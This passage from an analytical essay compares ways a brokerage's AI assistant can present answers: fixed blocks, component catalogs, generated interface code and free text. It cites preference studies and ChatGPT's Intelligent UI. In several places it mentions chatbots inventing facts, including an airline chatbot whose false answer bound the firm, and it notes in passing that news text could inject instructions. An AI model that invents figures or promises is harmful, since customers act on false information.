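|---|---|
| 40 | 44% |
| 80 | 51% |
| 160 | 58% |
| 700 | 73% |
| 1,400 | 80% |

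At first, adding 40 blocks raises coverage by seven percentage points, but the last seven points require 700 blocks. Real requests may be more concentrated than these figures imply, which would help the firm, but some will always be too rare to justify a block.

Rare questions can be important. Few customers ask how to close the account of a parent who has died, but the procedure is complicated and a mistake can be serious. A firm that ranks new blocks only by the number of requests will reach such questions last. It could rank them higher, or at least send them straight to an employee.

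"Why" questions are difficult for another reason. A block can answer one if the explanation is a calculation, as in Ask IBKR's performance attribution. Suppose technology shares make up 60 per cent of a portfolio and rise 9 per cent, while the other 40 per cent rises 2 per cent. The portfolio gains

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 per cent,

and the block can show that technology contributed 5.4 of the 6.2 points. It cannot explain why technology shares rose, because that depends on company results, interest rates and other people's expectations. The firm could show relevant headlines beside the chart, but then the customer has to work out which of them matters.

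The catalog has no blocks for comparisons its developers didn't foresee. A brokerage customer might ask how the portfolio would have done without the sale in March, or whether the shares bought on a friend's advice did better than the rest. Developers could build the calculation for the first question once they know customers want it. For the second, the brokerage has never recorded which shares the friend recommended, so the customer would have to name them, and the catalog would need a block that accepts such a list.

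## Comparison with free text and with generated interfaces

The brokerage's predefined blocks cannot show a customer how their portfolio would have performed without the sale in March. Free text or a generated interface could, but with weaker guarantees about what appears on the screen.

Say the customer sold 100 shares at $50 in March, and the price on 20 June is $62. Five assistants might respond as follows:

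- A fixed-block assistant shows the "no match" reply.
- An assistant that composes layouts from a catalog shows a card reading "$1,200 more without the sale" above a table of the customer's trades.
- An assistant that writes interface code builds a page with a slider for moving the date of the sale.
- An assistant that cites its sources writes, "You would have $1,200 more," with links to the trade record and the current price.
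- A plain chatbot writes the same sentence without links.

The $1,200 is 100 × ($62 − $50), which is right only if the customer kept the $5,000 from the sale in cash. If the customer put it into an index fund that has since gained 8 per cent, that investment is now worth $5,400 and the sale cost only $800. Any of the last four assistants could miss this, including the one whose links are both correct.

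### How the five compare

The ratings below are for a service like the brokerage's, where customers ask about their own money. A "good" for upkeep means little work.

| | Fixed blocks | Catalog layouts | Interface code | Text with sources | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing invented facts | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Range of requests | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
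| Advance review | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Explanation | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| Accessibility | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Good |
| Upkeep | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

Fixed blocks are the best at preventing invented facts because the model has no field in which to write one. How well a catalog prevents them depends on the components it contains. In Lynx's *OpenUI*, for example, the model writes expressions such as `Card(...)` and `Button(...)` from a library that the application controls. If a card accepts text, the model can put a false figure in it. With interface code and plain text, the model writes all the words and numbers. Links let customers check a written answer, but only if they follow them. In the Moffatt case, the airline's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer.

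An assistant can attempt almost any request in plain text or interface code. The examples in *Generative UI* include a memory game and a page about the history of clocks. With a catalog, the assistant can combine components in ways that no developer planned, but it cannot use a component that the catalog lacks. If the firm requires a source for every claim, an assistant that writes text with sources can answer fewer requests. It could not answer the question about the March sale, for example, because no document contains the answer and the links can support only the two prices.

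Before launch, reviewers can test a fixed block completely. They can test a catalog only one component at a time, and the other three only by sampling outputs. A firm that uses text with sources can approve the documents in advance, but not the sentences a model will write from them.

Text is well suited to explanation because it can include reasons, definitions and exceptions. A model that writes code can add an interactive experiment. When asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, the system in *Generative UI* built a page where readers move sliders to grow a snowflake pattern step by step. Catalog layouts can combine written explanations with existing components such as charts, but not with a new simulation. Fixed blocks can explain only what developers have already coded as a calculation or written as text.

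Text is the easiest format to make accessible. A screen reader, which reads a display aloud for blind users, or a voice assistant on the phone can read it in order. A listener can't easily follow a link, but still gets the answer. A chart needs a spoken version, which the brokerage's software could produce by filling in a template such as "From 1 January to 20 June, your technology shares rose 9 per cent and the S&P 500 rose 8 per cent." This keeps the model's words out of the answer, but developers have to write a template for every block, and few people want to hear a table of forty holdings read aloud. The menus for correcting the account or period also have to become spoken questions.

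Catalog designers can start from components that already work with screen readers. OpenAI's *UI guidelines* offer developers of ChatGPT plugins an optional library of accessible components. The model still chooses the order of the components, so a screen reader user might hear a table before learning what it is about. Generated interface code gets the lowest rating because nobody can test each page before a customer opens it. Li and colleagues found inaccessible elements in generated pages, though newer models may do better.

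Fixed blocks need the most upkeep, since each new kind of question needs another block. Components in a catalog can be reused, so fewer of them cover more requests. Generated interface code needs no blocks, but its quality depends heavily on the model. In the tests for *Generative UI*, 29 per cent of pages had errors with Gemini 2.0 Flash and none did with Gemini 3. A firm would therefore have to retest whenever it changed models. It would also have to maintain the model's instructions and the programs that repair common mistakes. Text with sources needs an up-to-date collection of documents. Plain text has the fewest parts to maintain.

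### Which answers people prefer

Two studies asked people to choose between generated interfaces and ordinary chat answers. In both, the model wrote the interface's code.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, built their system on Claude 3.7. The model first writes down what the user needs and plans the screens. It then describes how each part of the interface should react, using a finite state machine:

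*M* = (*S*, *E*, δ, *s*₀)

Here *S* is the set of states the part can be in, *E* is the set of user actions, δ is the rule that gives the next state, and *s*₀ is the starting state. A performance chart could start in `year_to_date`, and δ would move it to `past_year` when the user taps "12 months". The model next writes the code. It can use ready-made clocks, maps and charts, and it can add anything else. It then scores several versions out of 100 and revises the best one until a version reaches 90 or five rounds have passed.

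Chen and colleagues tested the system on 100 requests written by Claude 3.7, spread evenly over ten topics. They recruited 428 people in the United States, all of whom had a degree and used chatbots regularly. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority verdict was used. Agreement between the judges was moderate (0.525 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

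*Generative UI*, a paper by Google researchers, tests a system that writes a complete web page, which the user's browser displays as it is. The test used 92 of 100 real prompts taken from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots. It compared the system's pages with alternatives, including pages that independent web developers had made for the same prompts, presumably often with AI tools, since the researchers encouraged their use. Two people judged each pair.

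| Study | Generated interface compared with | Preferred the generated interface | Preferred the alternative | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 chat | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o chat | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7, simply told to answer with an interface | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| *Generative UI* | Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
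| *Generative UI* | Text with headings, lists and tables (markdown) | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| *Generative UI* | Top Google Search result | 90% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| *Generative UI* | Page made by an expert | 35.3% | 50.0% | 14.7% |

Chen and colleagues summarise their result as "up to a 72% improvement in human preference". The figure is in percentage points, the difference between 84 and 12 per cent in the first row. Against GPT-4o the gap was 39 points. The comparison with Claude 3.7 may have put Claude at a disadvantage. About 26 per cent of its chat answers came with an artifact, such as a document or a small program in a separate window, and the researchers kept only the text, which may have removed the most useful part of some answers.

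*Generative UI* also gives each format an Elo score, a rating system that chess players use. If one format scores *D* points more than another, its expected share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Generated pages scored 1,736 and markdown 1,438, so *D* is 298 and the expected share for generated pages is about 0.85. Expert pages scored 1,800, so their expected share against generated pages is about 0.59. People therefore preferred expert pages to generated ones, but by a much smaller margin than they preferred generated pages to markdown.

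Neither study tested fixed blocks. *Generative UI* mentions systems in which a model fills in predefined widgets, which it calls "Templated UI", but leaves them out of the comparison. The expert pages are the closest to blocks, because people designed them. But each expert page answered a single prompt, whereas a block has to serve thousands of customers with different holdings. The two studies are good evidence that people often prefer an interactive display to a long text. They do not show whether customers would prefer the brokerage's standard chart to text by as wide a margin, or whether they would prefer it to a page written for their question.

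### Why preference is a poor guide to accuracy

Chen and colleagues asked people to compare the answers on fit with the request, efficiency, usability, ease of learning, clarity, visual appeal and satisfaction, but not on accuracy. The gap was widest on visual appeal, where people preferred the generated interface to GPT-4o by 80 to 13 per cent, compared with 54 to 41 per cent on efficiency.

The raters often could not check the content. One request, "I want to visualize my company's sales data", included no sales figures, so the raters could judge the design of a chart but not whether its numbers were right. Generated interfaces did best on this topic, data analysis and visualisation, with 93.8 per cent of preferences. They did worst on advanced AI and machine learning, with 50.0 per cent, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary text still works well for mathematical explanations.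 These percentages are rough because each topic had only ten requests.

For the same reason, a rater comparing two answers about someone else's portfolio might choose an attractive page that gives the return as 14 per cent over a dull paragraph that gives the correct figure of 9 per cent. Raters can also miss safety problems, because a page that secretly sends what the user types to another company can look the same as one that doesn't.

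The raters for *Generative UI* did not have to wait either, because they saw finished pages. The system often takes a minute or two to produce a page, though showing it while the model is still writing cuts the wait by about half. A wait that long may be acceptable for a lesson on fractals, but a customer who wants to see a balance before paying a bill would probably give up.

### ChatGPT's Intelligent UI

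ChatGPT, the largest chatbot, now chooses between text and interactive elements for each question. OpenAI released this feature, Intelligent UI, with GPT-6 on 7 October 2026 and promised faster answers with visual content that people can explore and use directly. Users can also ask for an interactive version of a plain-text answer at any time (Wheatley, 2026, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*). In one demonstration, a user asked how to assemble a seven-speed bicycle, and ChatGPT showed pictures of the main parts, each with a button for learning more.

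OpenAI said at a press briefing that ChatGPT builds these displays from a library of components that the models learned to use in training. The model arranges the components anew for each answer and supplies much of the content. In the table's terms, Intelligent UI combines catalog layouts with free text. The format is unpublished, so it is unclear how far the model can change what a component does.

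In another demonstration, a user asked for a plan for a lamb roast and got a recipe that recalculated the ingredients for a different number of guests. Such a design can guarantee that the recalculation is correct, but not that the model's original quantities are. If the model mistakenly writes 1 kilogram of lamb for eight people instead of 2, the component gives 1.5 kilograms for twelve people instead of 3.

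*I made 4 apps with ChatGPT's Intelligent UI* (Pathak, 2026) reports mixed results. A bill splitter worked well and allowed for tips and unequal shares. A planner for a three-day trip to Goa was also useful, partly because ChatGPT asked which areas and activities Pathak wanted and then revised the plan. A page about Formula 1 racing listed only the top three drivers and did not update itself, so Pathak would have had to repeat the request the next week. A coffee-brewing guide looked impressive, but its timer never worked, even after ChatGPT rebuilt the whole guide. The guide also kept the user's notes only for that session.

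Pathak describes the interfaces as mostly tabs, tables and questions, which fits OpenAI's description of a component library. Four requests from one person are too few to establish how often such interfaces fail, but fixed blocks are good at avoiding both kinds of failure. A block connected to a live source would show the current standings each time it loaded, and the developer of a timer block would have tested the start button before releasing it.

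### The complaint that every answer looks alike

If a catalog has only one type of chart, one table and one card, every answer is built from those three blocks. An answer about dividends then looks much like an answer about risk, even if a different display would explain risk better. *Generative UI* anticipates a time when a model makes a suitable interface for each need, so people no longer have to pick from a finite library. Its fractal page supports this view, since no general catalog would include a tool for growing snowflakes.

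The usual reply is that people can use a familiar component without learning it. One rater in the study by Chen and colleagues preferred the chat answer for this reason, calling the generated interface "a somewhat complex and unfamiliar app". Familiarity also makes information easier to check. A brokerage customer who knows that the dates are always under the title can find them at a glance, whereas on a page a model has just designed, they could be anywhere, or missing.

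Companies can also use catalogs without their apps all looking the same. Google intends A2UI to work with a company's existing design system, so the brokerage's chart would match the rest of its app and look different from a bank's. Shared component libraries, however, tend to make apps look more alike. OpenAI offers its library to plugin developers so that their work matches ChatGPT's design, and two brokers that used it would have similar cards.

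The system in *Generative UI* can give all its pages a consistent style if the instructions specify colours and fonts, so a firm's custom interfaces could all look like its own. Familiar components also make controls work the same way and put facts in the same places, which matters more when mistakes are expensive. A lesson, a game or a holiday plan gains more from variety, and a wrong button there does little harm. For account balances and trades, consistency is mostly an advantage, although neither preference study measured whether people make fewer errors with familiar components.

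### Mixed designs

The brokerage could keep its blocks and loosen the restriction only where customers want something the blocks don't offer. Each way of loosening it removes a different guarantee.

Captions add a small amount of free text to a predefined block. For example, a model might write below a chart, "Your technology shares rose 9 per cent, ahead of the S&P 500 at 8 per cent." Ordinary software checks both numbers against the chart's data and confirms that "ahead of" matches the order of the two returns. If either check fails, the customer sees the chart without a caption. The model that writes the caption needs only the chart's settings and the two returns, so text from a news article never reaches it and cannot inject instructions.

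If the assistant writes the captions, the firm can no longer guarantee that developers wrote every sentence on the screen. Software can check numbers and a few comparative words, but a caption such as "Strong chip sales lifted your technology shares 9 per cent" can contain a correct number and an unsupported cause. If 3 per cent of 100,000 captions contained an error and the check caught four out of five of those, 600 would still be wrong. Developers could restrict captions to a short list of words, but the assistant's captions might then have no advantage over ones the developers wrote themselves.

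A bigger change is to answer general questions in free text and use blocks for anything about an account. A customer who asks what an index fund is would get a paragraph, while one who asks how their technology shares have done would get the chart. If the model that writes the paragraphs has no access to customer records, it cannot look up a balance and misquote or leak it. But customers can type their own holdings into a question, and the model may then write false figures about those holdings.

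This design gives up protection against invented facts, unauthorised promises and unlicensed advice in every general answer. It also makes safety depend on sorting questions correctly. "Is there a fee for moving my account to another broker?" sounds general, but it needs a stored reply because it concerns the firm's own terms, and a made-up answer could bind the firm, as one did Air Canada. If the brokerage receives a million questions a year, 300,000 of them about accounts, and the software missorts 2 per cent of those, 6,000 questions will get free text instead of a stored block.

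The brokerage could also let the model compose a new layout for each request and show a fixed block only when validation fails. A customer who asks for an overview might get two charts, a table and a card. If the layout contains an unknown component, the software shows the ordinary comparison chart instead. This chart uses only the settings that passed validation and lists them at the top.

The firm gets more variety but loses the guarantee that reviewers have approved every kind of screen. The fallback helps only with errors that software can detect. A layout that places a one-month chart beside a one-year chart is valid, so the customer sees it. The fallback would have the same limit if the model wrote interface code. Gemini 3 produced no page errors in the *Generative UI* tests, so the fallback would seldom appear, and a working page with a false return would still reach the customer.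 Of the mixed designs here, this one offers the least protection relative to the freedom it allows, unless the catalog has no text fields and the software fetches all the values.

If the software hands the conversation to a person, the customer sees no text written by the model. For example, when a customer asks, "Should I sell my technology shares?", the software offers a call with a licensed adviser. The adviser can ask when the customer plans to retire and how large a loss they could bear. A block can do this only if developers have planned the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

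When employees answer questions, the firm gives up immediate replies and approved wording, and an adviser can misremember a fee or promise too much. The firm also pays for the advisers' time. If employees answer 10 per cent of a million questions a year and spend ten minutes on each, the work takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. Having a model draft the answers would save some of that time, but the model's errors could then reach customers again.
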